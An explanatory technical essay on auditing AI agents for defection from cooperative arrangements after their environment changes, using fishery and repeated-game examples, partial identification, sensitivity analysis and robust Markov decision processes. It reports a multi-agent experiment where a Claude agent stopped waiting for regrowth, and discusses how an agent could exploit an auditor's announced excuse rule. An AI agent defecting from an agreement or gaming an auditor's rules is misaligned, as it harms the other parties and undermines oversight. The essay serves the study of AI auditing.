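# Judging an AI agent after its environment changes: sensitivity analysis and partial identification when the environment model may be wrong

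## Why a wrong environment model can turn adaptation into apparent defection

AI agents sometimes share a task or a resource with other agents under an arrangement that requires each to show some restraint. When the environment changes, their conduct usually changes too. An agent adapts if it makes a change that a cooperating agent would make in the new conditions. It defects if it departs from what a cooperating agent would do in a way that harms the arrangement. An auditor (a regulator, the company running the agents or monitoring software) has to use the record to distinguish adaptation from defection.

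To judge whether an agent defected, the auditor compares its actions, or their results, with those expected of a cooperating agent in the same position. The logs record what the agent did and what resulted, but the auditor needs an environment model to work out what a cooperating agent would have done. This model describes how the environment responds to actions after the change, including how the other agents behave. If it is wrong, the auditor can mistake an agent that adapted well for a defector, or overlook one that did defect.

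Adaptation and defection can look the same in a log of an agent's actions. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put teams of five language-model agents in a simulated orchard where a picked tree regrows only while other apples remain nearby. Every team eventually stripped the orchard, but five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it going much longer than the other teams did by waiting for apples to regrow. A single Claude agent placed among four other models gave up waiting, and wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". An auditor who assumes that the other four agents were holding back would conclude from the log of who picked what that Claude defected. If the auditor instead assumes that they would strip the trees whatever Claude did, the same log is consistent with cooperation, because leaving apples would have saved nothing and a cooperating agent might well have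 picked them too.

Agents judged to have defected may soon face penalties. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes learning agents that predict one another's defections from observed behaviour and impose harsher penalties the more often they detect one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes audits that replay episodes under counterfactual conditions, with responses that escalate from closer scrutiny to sanctions. Under either scheme, an agent could be penalised because someone else's model was wrong.

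### A shared stock, healthy or depleted

The standard form for an environment model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution over the states, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

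A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history, but the simplest kind depends only on the current state. The reference policy, which is the rule a cooperating agent would follow in the new environment, will be of this simple kind here. Fixing such a policy π turns the process into a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of π(s, a) P(s, a, s′) over all actions a.

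In the simplest useful example, several agents harvest a shared fishery whose stock is either healthy or depleted in each period. After the climate changes, the auditor's model assumes that under restrained harvesting (the reference policy), a healthy stock stays healthy with probability 0.8 and becomes depleted with probability 0.2, while a depleted stock recovers with probability 0.4. Let h be the long-run share of periods in which the stock is healthy. A healthy period can follow either a healthy or a depleted one, so h = 0.8h + 0.4(1 − h), which gives h = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 66.7%. This is the counterfactual baseline, the outcome the reference policy would have produced after the change.

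In 400 observations since the change, the auditor finds the stock healthy 220 times, or 55%. This is a shortfall of 11.7 percentage points from the baseline, and it counts against the agent if the auditor relies on this one model.

Bad luck alone would very rarely produce the evidence behind that verdict. If the true share were 66.7%, 400 independent observations would show 55% or less about once in a million tries. Independence is a simplification, since a healthy stock tends to stay healthy, but not an extreme one. In this chain, the correlation between the stock's state now and its state k periods later is 0.4 to the power k, which falls to about 1% after five periods, so observations that far apart are nearly independent. The weak point is the 66.7% figure, and another thousand observations of the stock under the agent's actual harvesting would not make it more trustworthy.

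### A baseline that nobody observes

The climate changed once, and the agent harvested in only one way. Nobody therefore observed this stock under restrained harvesting in the new climate, unless the agent did hold back, which is the point in dispute. The economist Charles Manski describes the same problem in medical trials in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), where he calls the outcome of the treatment a patient did not receive "necessarily unobservable". Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Taufiq's version, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2024), is that observational data do not determine the effect of an action without added assumptions.

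In reinforcement learning, where agents learn policies from rewards, this task is called off-policy evaluation. It estimates how a target policy would perform, using data generated by a different policy, the behaviour policy. Here the target is the reference policy, and the behaviour policy is whatever the agent was really doing. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that "counterfactual" can mean two things in this setting, either what would happen in general under the target policy or what would have happened in one particular run, given everything that did happen in it. Estimating the second requires a fully specified causal model. The 66.7% figure is counterfactual only in the first sense.

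An auditor can design a test that avoids most of this trouble. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test language-model agents for collusion by measuring how far their joint result falls below a cooperative one. They use one-step assignment problems with an objective that the auditor has written down, so the auditor can calculate what any other choice would have yielded. They chose such problems because in longer interactions it is hard to separate what the agents did from what the environment permitted. The auditor of a fishery can't avoid the problem this way, because a stock depleted in one period is likely to be depleted in the next, whoever depleted it, and the auditor can't rerun the season.

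So the 0.8 and the 0.4 have to come from another source, perhaps records of the old climate with a correction, a simulator, or a similar fishery further south, and any of these can be wrong.

### Four ways for the model to be wrong

The simplest error is a wrong transition probability. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) calls exact knowledge of these probabilities a prohibitive assumption in practice, because they may be inaccurate or come from a limited number of samples. If the auditor estimated the recovery probability of 0.4 from 50 depleted periods, its standard error is about 0.07, and errors of that size matter. Suppose a healthy stock actually stays healthy with probability 0.75 and a depleted one recovers with probability 0.3. The baseline is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.25), or 54.5%, and the accused agent did slightly better than a cooperating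 one would have. The reference policy may shift as well. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that optimal policies can be sensitive to small changes in these probabilities, so an auditor who derived "restrained harvesting" by optimising within the model may have derived the wrong amount of restraint. Robust Markov decision processes (surveyed by Suilen, Badings and colleagues in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2024) replace the single set of numbers with an ambiguity set, which contains all the models the auditor is not willing to rule out.

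The model can also leave out a variable that matters. Taufiq gives the example of a drug that causes weight gain only in patients who carry a certain enzyme. Doctors who could see lab results prescribed it only to carriers, but the dataset does not record the enzyme. An analyst would conclude that the drug makes patients in general gain weight, and more data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident.

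In the fishery version, the auditor might take the 0.4 from other fisheries in the same new climate, where crews happened to hold back mostly in cool seasons. Cool water helps fish recover with or without restraint, but nobody recorded the temperature. The auditor therefore attributes the effect of cool water to restraint, and expects restraint to help more than it can in an average season.

An auditor can model the stock correctly and still be wrong about the agent. A cooperating agent acts on its own information and costs, and the auditor may know neither. If the new climate makes it expensive to reach the outer fishing grounds, a cooperating agent may fish closer in, and the auditor's model of restrained harvesting will no longer match what a restrained agent would do. The agent may also know more or less than the auditor. Taufiq's doctors knew more than the dataset contained. The agents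 in the simulated orchard knew much less than the people who built it. Each agent saw only an 11-by-11 patch of the map, the rules for payoffs and regrowth were one draw from more than 60 million possibilities, and in the fifth and last trial the agents were still learning which apples had the highest payoffs. An auditor who knew the rules could set a baseline that no agent in the orchard could meet. However, an auditor can't accept a claim of high costs or ignorance without checking it, since a defecting agent would have good reason to make the same claim.

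The environment model also includes the behaviour of the other agents. The 0.8 is based on the assumption that they will keep harvesting as the auditor expects. If a second fleet starts taking more after the change, the probability that a healthy stock stays healthy will fall below 0.8, no matter how restrained the audited agent is. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) makes the same observation about learning agents, noting that when teammates change their policies, the environment can seem to an agent to follow new dynamics even though nothing in it has changed.

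Performance records are not much help in locating the cause. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva built a detector that monitors only a team's rewards, and tested it on two changes, one to the colours of the landmarks the team had to find and one to the goal itself. On average, it raised about ten false alarms before each change, and its first alarm afterwards came about 260 episodes after the colour change and about 250 after the goal change. Its output is only a yes or a no, so an auditor would learn that something had changed but not what.

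There is a further difficulty with other agents, which I think of as the nastiest of the lot.

The other agents' behaviour in the record is partly a response to what the audited agent did, so the auditor can't assume it would have stayed the same in the baseline. If the audited agent had shown restraint, the others might have done the same, or they might have exploited it. In a companion game, in which agents must clean a river before apples will grow, Guo and colleagues found that Claude took on a growing share of the cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped.

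### Partial identification and sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis and partial identification, both much older than the auditing of AI agents, deal with conclusions that rest on doubtful assumptions. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a range without fixing its value. Suppose 1,000 fishers receive a questionnaire, 800 reply, and 60% of those report a good season. The share among all 1,000 lies between 48%, if none of the 200 who didn't reply had a good season, and 68%, if all of them did. Sending out 100,000 questionnaires with the same response rate would reduce sampling error but leave this range 20 points wide. Manski traces such bounds back to the econometrician Ragnar Frisch in 1934. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them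 because they were often so conservative. Manski developed the idea systematically from 1989 onwards. The procedure in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) is to find the range that the data alone allow, then add assumptions and report how far each one narrows it. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The auditor of the fishery is worse off than the survey-taker, because nearly all the data on what restraint would have achieved are missing, so most of the narrowing has to come from assumptions.

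In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst keeps the original conclusion and works out how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn it. The first such analysis is usually credited to Jerome Cornfield and colleagues in 1959. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that some gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield's group replied that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which they found implausible (Zhang and Small, 2026, *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*). Rosenbaum (1987), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Certain Permutation Inferences in Matched Observational Studies*, proposed a general method for studies that pair similar people. It allows two people who look alike on paper to differ in their odds of exposure by at most a factor Γ (gamma), and the analyst raises Γ until the conclusion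 fails. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports smoking data with 122 pairs in which exactly one member died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. At Γ = 6, a hidden trait could make the smoker the one who died in up to six-sevenths of the pairs, about 105, even if smoking were harmless, so chance could explain the observed 110. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, gives this threshold as 6 for smoking and 1.3 for a study that linked coffee to heart attacks.

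Γ is an example of a sensitivity parameter, and the value at which the conclusion fails is its breakdown value. As the pair 0.75 and 0.3 showed for the shared stock, errors of 5 and 10 points in the unlucky direction are enough to clear the agent. How likely such errors are depends on where the auditor got the numbers, and can't be calculated within the model. Even a reassuring breakdown value can mislead. Zhang and Small revisit a 1976 study in which terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer on average than similar patients who did not. Allowing for sampling error, hidden differences between the groups would have had to account for about 100 days of survival to explain the result away, which sounds like a lot. But the comparison had left out the stage of the disease, and later randomised trials found no effect. An auditor whose fishery model leaves out water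 temperature could make the same mistake.

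## Choosing the baseline and the rule for a verdict

Before working out how far to trust the environment model, the auditor has to decide what counts as cooperating after the change and how large a shortfall justifies an accusation. It is safer to decide both before opening the log, because an auditor who decides afterwards can usually find a definition and a threshold that give the verdict they expected.

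The agreement standard defines a cooperating agent as one that keeps the agreement, however the change affects its incentives. The sustainability standard defines it as a self-interested agent that cooperates as long as doing so is in its interest, given what the others will do if it stops. The two standards give the same reference policy if the change leaves incentives alone, but different ones if it makes breaking the agreement more rewarding.

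### Keeping the agreement

Treaty law mostly follows the agreement standard. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969) requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Article 62 lets a state withdraw after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, but the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* explains that states may invoke it only in exceptional cases. The conditions include that the old circumstances were essential to the state's decision to join and that the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A rise in the profit from cheating does not change the obligation, so it would be a weak ground for withdrawal.

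The standard can still excuse an agent for what it could not prevent. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, build this into a measure of responsibility. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had both braked, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6, so the chance of a crash would still have been 0.12. Mu and Najib subtract this from 1 and divide the remaining 0.88 between the cars, assigning 0.64 to the car with the better chance of stopping and 0.24 to the other. The measure makes allowance for the poor grip but not for the time either car could have saved by not braking.

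After a change, it may be unclear what keeping the agreement requires. *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games* points out that when payoffs vary over time, cooperation no longer corresponds to one fixed action. For example, a crew might have promised to land at most 100 tonnes when the stock could bear that much. If the stock can now bear only 60, landing 100 may undermine the agreement. The auditor has to decide whether the agreement was to stay under 100 tonnes or to preserve the stock, and write the answer into the reference policy.

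### What self-interest can sustain

The sustainability standard comes from the theory of repeated games, in which no court enforces anything and agents cooperate only because the others would stop if they cheated. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, applied the theory to firms that tacitly keep prices high. (A competition authority would want to end this kind of cooperation, but the reasoning carries over.)

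Suppose five firms share a market equally, and a firm that undercuts the others will lose future profits worth 40. A firm that cuts its price slightly can take the whole market for one period and gain about four times its current profit, so undercutting is profitable once each firm earns more than 10. If demand booms and the monopoly price would earn each firm 15, the firms can prevent undercutting only by lowering the price until each earns 10. An auditor who used the monopoly price as the baseline would conclude that all five had defected, although none had undercut the others.

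Bagwell and Staiger made a similar argument about tariffs in *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1990). A surge in imports makes it more tempting for a country to raise its tariff unilaterally, so a trade agreement that rests on self-interest has to let tariffs rise somewhat during surges. Bown and Crowley tested this in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements* (2013), using US tariff increases against 49 countries from 1997 to 2006. When recent import growth was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a new antidumping tariff was 35% higher. Bown and Crowley interpret such tariffs as a way of staying in the agreement.

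The 35% fits that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because a government that gave in to temptation would also raise tariffs after a surge. In theory, the two differ in how much they raise the tariff. A cooperating government raises it only enough to keep the temptation in check, while a defecting one sets whatever tariff suits it best. But the 35% reflects only whether a new tariff appeared, not how large it was.

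### A game in which the standards disagree

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose in each period whether to cooperate or defect. In this example, each receives a reward of 3 if both cooperate and a punishment payoff of 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the other receives the sucker's payoff of −3. Both agents have a discount factor of 0.65, so a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.65 to them now.

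The harshest threat that could sustain cooperation is the grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other agent defects and then defecting for ever. Against a grim-trigger partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. An agent that defects now earns T once and 1 in every later period, which is worth T + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

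3/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1).

Suppose T was 4 before the change. Cooperation then required a discount factor of at least 1/3, and the agents' discount factor was 0.65. After the change, the auditor can establish only that T lies between 5 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.65, cooperation is sustainable only up to T = 6.71, which falls inside that interval.

| Temptation payoff T | Discount factor needed | Agreement standard expects | Sustainability standard expects |
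|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | cooperation | cooperation |
| 6 | 0.60 | cooperation | cooperation |
| 7 | 0.67 | cooperation | defection |
| 8 | 0.71 | cooperation | defection |

An agent that defects after the change fails the agreement standard for every value of T in the interval. It fails the sustainability standard only if T is at most 6.71, so that standard's baseline depends on a number the auditor doesn't know. The baseline also depends on the discount factor, which is even harder to observe. The limit on T would be 6 with a discount factor of 0.6 and 7.67 with a discount factor of 0.7.

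There is also more than one test of whether cooperation is "sustainable". The grim-trigger condition leaves out the sucker's payoff, which an agent gets when it alone cooperates, because the condition assumes the agent is certain that its partner will cooperate. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, compares this condition with a stricter test called risk dominance. Cooperation passes the stricter test if the grim trigger is still the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to play the grim trigger or to defect always. With the payoffs above, the agent would need a discount factor of at least (T + 1)/(T + 3), which is 0.75 at T = 5 and more than 0.65 for every T above 3. By this test, cooperation was too risky even before the change, so the agent has an excuse whatever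 the value of T.

People's behaviour doesn't settle which test to use. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers. In the seventh repeated game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when the grim trigger could sustain cooperation, compared with 14% when it couldn't. When cooperation was also risk dominant, the figure was only 56%. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) found that changing the sucker's payoff affects cooperation whether or not the players can talk. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives another threshold for players who can talk first, and finds that it helps predict their behaviour. An auditor who adopts the sustainability standard has to choose among these thresholds and defend the choice.

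### Whether changed incentives excuse

The main argument against accepting temptation as an excuse is that agreements exist for the occasions when an agent would gain by breaking them. If the agent would have cooperated anyway, no agreement was needed. The excuse also favours impatient agents. With a discount factor of 0.3, cooperation would be unsustainable for any T above 3.86, so an agent that impatient would have had an excuse even at the old payoff of 4. An AI agent's discount factor may be a setting that its operator chose.

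But demanding more cooperation than incentives support can leave everyone with less of it. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, if tariffs couldn't rise during a surge, the importing country would defect, and permanently high tariffs would replace the agreement. And if any self-interested agent would have defected at T = 8, we learn little about a particular agent by accusing it of defecting then.

The sustainability standard is hard to use for verdicts because it is circular. What an agent can sustain depends on what will happen to it if it defects, including what the auditor will do. In the game above, a fine of 1.3 for defecting first would raise the limit on T from 6.71 to just over 8, so cooperation would have a higher payoff than defection across the whole interval. But if the auditor makes it known that it will excuse defection when the temptation is above 6.71, the fine disappears in those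 cases, and defection has the higher payoff because the auditor excuses it. Mu and Najib study agents that reason this way, weighing expected reward against the responsibility they would bear.

So when the auditor can read an agreement, the agreement standard is the better basis for a verdict. The sustainability standard is more useful for deciding how to respond, since replacing an agent that defected at T = 8 will achieve little if its successor faces the same payoffs. Some agreements already allow for temptation. World Trade Organization rules let governments exceed their tariff limits under certain conditions, and a government that meets those conditions is keeping the agreement. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, consider how to design such agreements when only the government knows how much political pressure it is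 under. If the agents merely fell into a habit of mutual restraint, they made no promise, so the auditor can use only the sustainability standard.

### A verdict with three outcomes

Once the auditor has fixed the reference policy, each environment model m implies a shortfall:

D(m) = V(reference policy, m) − V(agent's conduct, m).

Here V is whatever the auditor is measuring, such as tonnes of fish or the number of cooperative moves, and a positive D means that the agent fell below the baseline. Taking D over every model in the ambiguity set gives a range from a smallest shortfall, D_min, to a largest, D_max. The auditor also chooses a tolerance τ, the largest shortfall that they are prepared to overlook. The rule is then:

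- accuse if D_min is greater than τ;
- clear if D_max is at most τ;
- otherwise, return "undetermined".

In the repeated game, let the shortfall be 1 if the agent defects where the reference policy cooperates and 0 if they act alike, and set the tolerance at 0. An agent that defected has a shortfall of 1 for every T under the agreement standard, so the auditor accuses it. Under the sustainability standard, its shortfall is 1 up to T = 6.71 and 0 beyond that, so the verdict is undetermined. The fishery verdict is also undetermined if the set contains both models tried earlier, whose shortfalls were 11.7 and −0.5 percentage points, and the tolerance is anywhere from zero up to 11.7.

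The ambiguity set gives the possible values of T without assigning them probabilities. About 57% of the interval from 5 to 8 lies below 6.71, but that would mean a 57% chance that the agent defected only if every value of T in the interval were equally likely.

More data of the same kind may not settle the verdict, as with the questionnaires sent to fishers. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) gives a simple model in which the data estimate a number μ, and the true effect lies within a known distance k of μ. If the effect is a shortfall, the auditor accuses the agent when μ is above τ + k and clears it when μ is at most τ − k. The undetermined band is 2k wide, however large the sample. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in public policy. If an intervention's possible effects include both positive and negative values, the data don't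 show whether it would do any good.

The accusing part of the rule has a precedent in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, where Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) divide the blame for a team's poor performance among its members when the auditor knows each member's policy only to within a set. They require that an agent never receive more blame just because the auditor is unsure of the agents' policies. They call this requirement Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To meet it, they give each agent the smallest blame that any combination of policies in the set would justify.

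In their simulations, the blame computed from a single best estimate of the policies was typically too high, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Taking the minimum blame over the set of possible policies never assigned an agent too much, but the total blame assigned shrank as the uncertainty grew. This protection holds only if the set contains the true policies. Likewise, an auditor's ambiguity set has to contain the true environment model.

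Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a method that never blames anyone is perfectly robust, but may have bad effects because agents then face no penalty for behaving badly. A low minimum shortfall also can't distinguish an agent that certainly cooperated from one the auditor knows almost nothing about. The three-way rule separates them by also using the largest shortfall.

Statistical theory doesn't require this rule. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. In ordinary choices between two treatments, where enough data would reveal which is better, the only undominated rules are those that act once the estimate passes some threshold. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that under partial identification no rule is dominated, however eccentric it is. The auditor therefore needs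 another principle for choosing a rule, which means judging how bad each kind of error is. Choosing the three-way rule assumes that neither error is worth risking while a model the auditor can't rule out supports the opposite verdict.

### Bounding the difference under one shared model

The shortfall is the difference between two quantities that depend on the same unknown environment. Finding a range for each quantity separately and then subtracting is easier, but the resulting range can be far too wide.

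Suppose a cooperating agent would have produced 10 + x tonnes and the audited agent produces 8 + x, where x is the effect of rainfall and lies somewhere between −2 and 2. The shortfall is (10 + x) − (8 + x) = 2, whatever the rainfall. If the auditor instead calculates a separate range for each agent, the baseline lies between 8 and 12 and the audited agent's yield between 6 and 10, so the shortfall could be anything from 8 − 10 = −2 to 12 − 6 = 6. With a tolerance of 1, the auditor should accuse, but an auditor using the separate ranges would return "undetermined". A shortfall of −2 would require a drought for the cooperating agent and heavy rain for the audited one in the same place and season.

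The problem remains even if the auditor measures the agent's yield. A yield of 9 tonnes means that x was 1, so the baseline was 11 and the shortfall was 2 again. Subtracting 9 from the full baseline range of 8 to 12 gives a shortfall between −1 and 3, because that range includes baselines for values of x that the measurement rules out. The auditor has to exclude those baselines before subtracting.

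Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, found the same problem in robust Markov decision processes. They asked when a new policy is certain to do at least as well as the current one. In one example, both policies pass through the same uncertain state. If things go well there, the new policy earns 11 and the current one 10, and if they go badly, the new policy earns −9 and the current one −10. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but the usual test rejects it because it compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the current policy's best, 10.

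A policy can even fail this test against itself, so an audit could fail to clear an agent that followed the reference policy exactly. If that policy earns either 10 or −10, depending on the model, the agent's shortfall calculated from separate ranges could be anywhere between −20 and 20, though it is 0 under every model.

Separate ranges can only widen the range of the shortfall, so they never lead the auditor to accuse or clear an agent that the exact range would have left undetermined. But they can leave the auditor without a verdict that the evidence would have supported. Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately accept a similar loss. Their exact minimum is hard to compute, so they bound its parts separately, which still protects against excess blame but assigns less blame overall.

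Computing the exact range of a difference between two policies can also be hard. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This holds even for a rectangular ambiguity set, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the rest. Rectangularity makes it easy to find the worst case for one policy, but computing a difference requires using the same transition probabilities for both policies.

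The problem becomes tractable if the auditor knows exactly how the environment responds to one of the two policies, because that policy's value is then a fixed number and only the other policy's value needs a range. An auditor is often close to this position, because the agent's actions produced the log, and a long log shows how the environment responded to them. Wherever the reference policy would have taken the same action in the same state, the auditor should use the logged response for both policies. The remaining uncertainty is about actions the reference policy would have taken but the agent did not.

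## Bounding the baseline over a set of environment models

The fishery's baseline of 66.7% assumes that a healthy stock stays healthy with probability 0.8 (its persistence) and that a depleted stock recovers with probability 0.4. Each value is a single guess. To get a range of baselines, the auditor has to decide which other values to allow, then find the lowest and highest baselines they produce.

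### Intervals from data

The simplest ambiguity set gives each transition probability its own interval. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, call the result an interval Markov decision process and use it to bound what would have happened in single episodes.

Suppose the auditor has records of 50 depleted periods at similar fisheries in the new climate where crews held back. The stock recovered after 20 of those periods. The Clopper-Pearson method turns this count into an interval for the recovery probability. For the lower limit, the auditor lowers the assumed probability until 20 or more recoveries in 50 would happen only 2.5% of the time, which gives 0.26. For the upper limit, the auditor raises it until 20 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, which gives 0.55. If the periods are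 independent and share one recovery probability, intervals made this way contain it at least 95% of the time, however small the sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee and is easier to work out by hand, but its interval is wider, from 0.21 to 0.59.

With 40 recoveries in 100 depleted periods, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the recovery probability shrinks to between 0.30 and 0.50. If the stock stayed healthy after 80 of 100 healthy periods, the interval for persistence runs from 0.71 to 0.87. From here on, the fishery example assumes an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, which is roughly the uncertainty that would remain after a hundred observations of each state.

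The 95% applies to each interval separately, but the auditor needs all of them to hold at once. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error among them. With two intervals, each has to hold 97.5% of the time, which widens the one based on 50 periods to 0.25–0.57. In a model with 300 uncertain probabilities, each interval has to hold 99.98% of the time, which in large samples makes it almost twice as wide as a 95% interval.

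Checking the data repeatedly causes a similar problem. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical routine of gathering samples, computing bounds, and repeating if the bounds are too broad. An auditor who computes an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during sampling has about a 19% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. Kueffner and colleagues instead construct confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all contain the true value with a stated probability, however often the analyst looks.

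All these intervals measure sampling error only. They make no allowance for the possibility that the fish in the southern fishery breed faster.

### Data gathered after the change

The fishery's own log has the advantage of coming from the right waters and climate, but the accused agent was harvesting the whole time, so the log records how the stock responded to that harvesting.

Suppose the stock stayed healthy after 154 of its 220 healthy periods and recovered after 66 of its 180 depleted ones. An auditor who used these figures for the environment model would set persistence at 0.70 and recovery at 0.367. The baseline would then be 0.367/(0.367 + 0.30), or 55%, exactly the share of healthy periods the agent achieved. In a long log, the stock leaves the healthy state about as often as it returns to it, so probabilities estimated from the log reproduce the log's own share of healthy periods.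 An auditor using this baseline would therefore clear every agent, including one that had depleted the stock.

If the log records actions as well as states, the auditor can restrict the estimate to periods in which the agent did what the reference policy would have done, though there may be few of them. If the agent held back in 12 depleted periods and the stock recovered after 5 of them, the 95% interval for the probability of recovery runs from 0.15 to 0.72. A drawback is that the interval is wider for agents that cooperated less often, which makes them more likely to receive an "undetermined" verdict.

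Even those periods may be misleading, because the other fleets were still reacting to the agent's earlier actions. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) mentions "policy-dependent feedback effects" among the settings where it is hard to commit to a single set of transition probabilities.

The log still gives a lower bound on the baseline if restraint never harms the stock and the agent harvested at least as much as a restrained agent would have. Persistence and recovery would then both have been at least as high under restraint as they were in the log. Sampling error aside, the baseline is therefore at least 55% and the shortfall can't be negative. The bound doesn't show how large the shortfall is, and it fails if the other fleets respond to restraint by taking more than the agent gave up.

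### Distances and outside knowledge

When a state has more than two possible successors, the auditor can allow every distribution within some distance of the estimate. Grand-Clément calls this the typical approach in applications. Two measures of distance are common.

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A ball of radius 0.2 around the estimate contains every distribution that the auditor can reach by moving at most 0.1 of probability between next states. For three next states and 100 observations, a standard bound gives a radius of 0.31 at the 95% confidence level.

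The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution p from the estimate p̂ is the sum of p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) over all next states s′. It is zero if the two are the same, and infinite if p gives any weight to a next state that has probability zero in the estimate. This matters to an auditor because, if nobody has yet seen the stock collapse completely, an estimate based on simple counts gives collapse zero probability, and so does every model in a Kullback-Leibler ball around it. An L1 ball around the same estimate includes some models that give collapse a positive probability.

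Knowledge from outside the data can widen or narrow a set of environment models. A biologist who knows that the southern fish breed faster can tell the auditor to extend the recovery interval downwards, while one who knows the species well may be able to rule out part of an interval that is consistent with the counts.

### One step by hand

Suppose that restrained harvesting in some state can lead to one of three next states, worth 10, 6 and 0, and that the auditor estimates their probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected value is 5 + 1.8 + 0 = 6.8. If each estimate may be off by up to 0.1, the first probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the second between 0.2 and 0.4, and the third between 0.1 and 0.3.

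To find the lowest expected value, the auditor starts with every probability at its lower limit. These limits add up to 0.7, so 0.3 remains to be assigned. The auditor adds as much of it to the worst next state as that state's interval permits, then moves to the next worst. The state worth 0 gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.3, and the state worth 6 gets the remaining 0.1. The probabilities are then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value is 4 + 1.8 + 0 = 5.8. To find the highest value, the auditor assigns the 0.3 starting with the best state, which gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an expected value of 7.8.

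The probabilities have to add up to 1. An auditor who forgot this and set each one to whichever limit looked worse would get 5.2, using values that add up to 0.9.

The shape of the set makes little difference here. The L1 ball of radius 0.2 also gives 5.8 to 7.8. A Kullback-Leibler ball just large enough to contain the worst distribution above gives 5.80 to 7.73.

### The robust Bellman equation

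The values 10, 6 and 0 came from nowhere in that example. In a real model, the value of a state is the total reward the auditor expects from there on, with later rewards discounted, so it depends on the values of the states that may follow. For a fixed reference policy π, the lowest values satisfy the worst-case Bellman equation:

v(s) = min over P of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + δ v(s′)]

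Here P ranges over the ambiguity set, r is the reward and δ is the discount factor. The highest values satisfy the same equation with "max" in place of "min".

To solve the equation, the auditor starts with any guess at the values, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the resulting values. Each round does the hand calculation above once for every state. A round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor δ, so when δ is 0.95, 135 rounds are enough to cut the error a thousandfold.

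Grand-Clément explains why this works by imagining an adversary who chooses the transition probabilities to make the policy do badly. Because the policy is fixed, only the adversary makes choices, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the admissible transition probabilities. Standard algorithms can solve this process. If the adversary can choose separately in each state, the same model is worst for every starting state.

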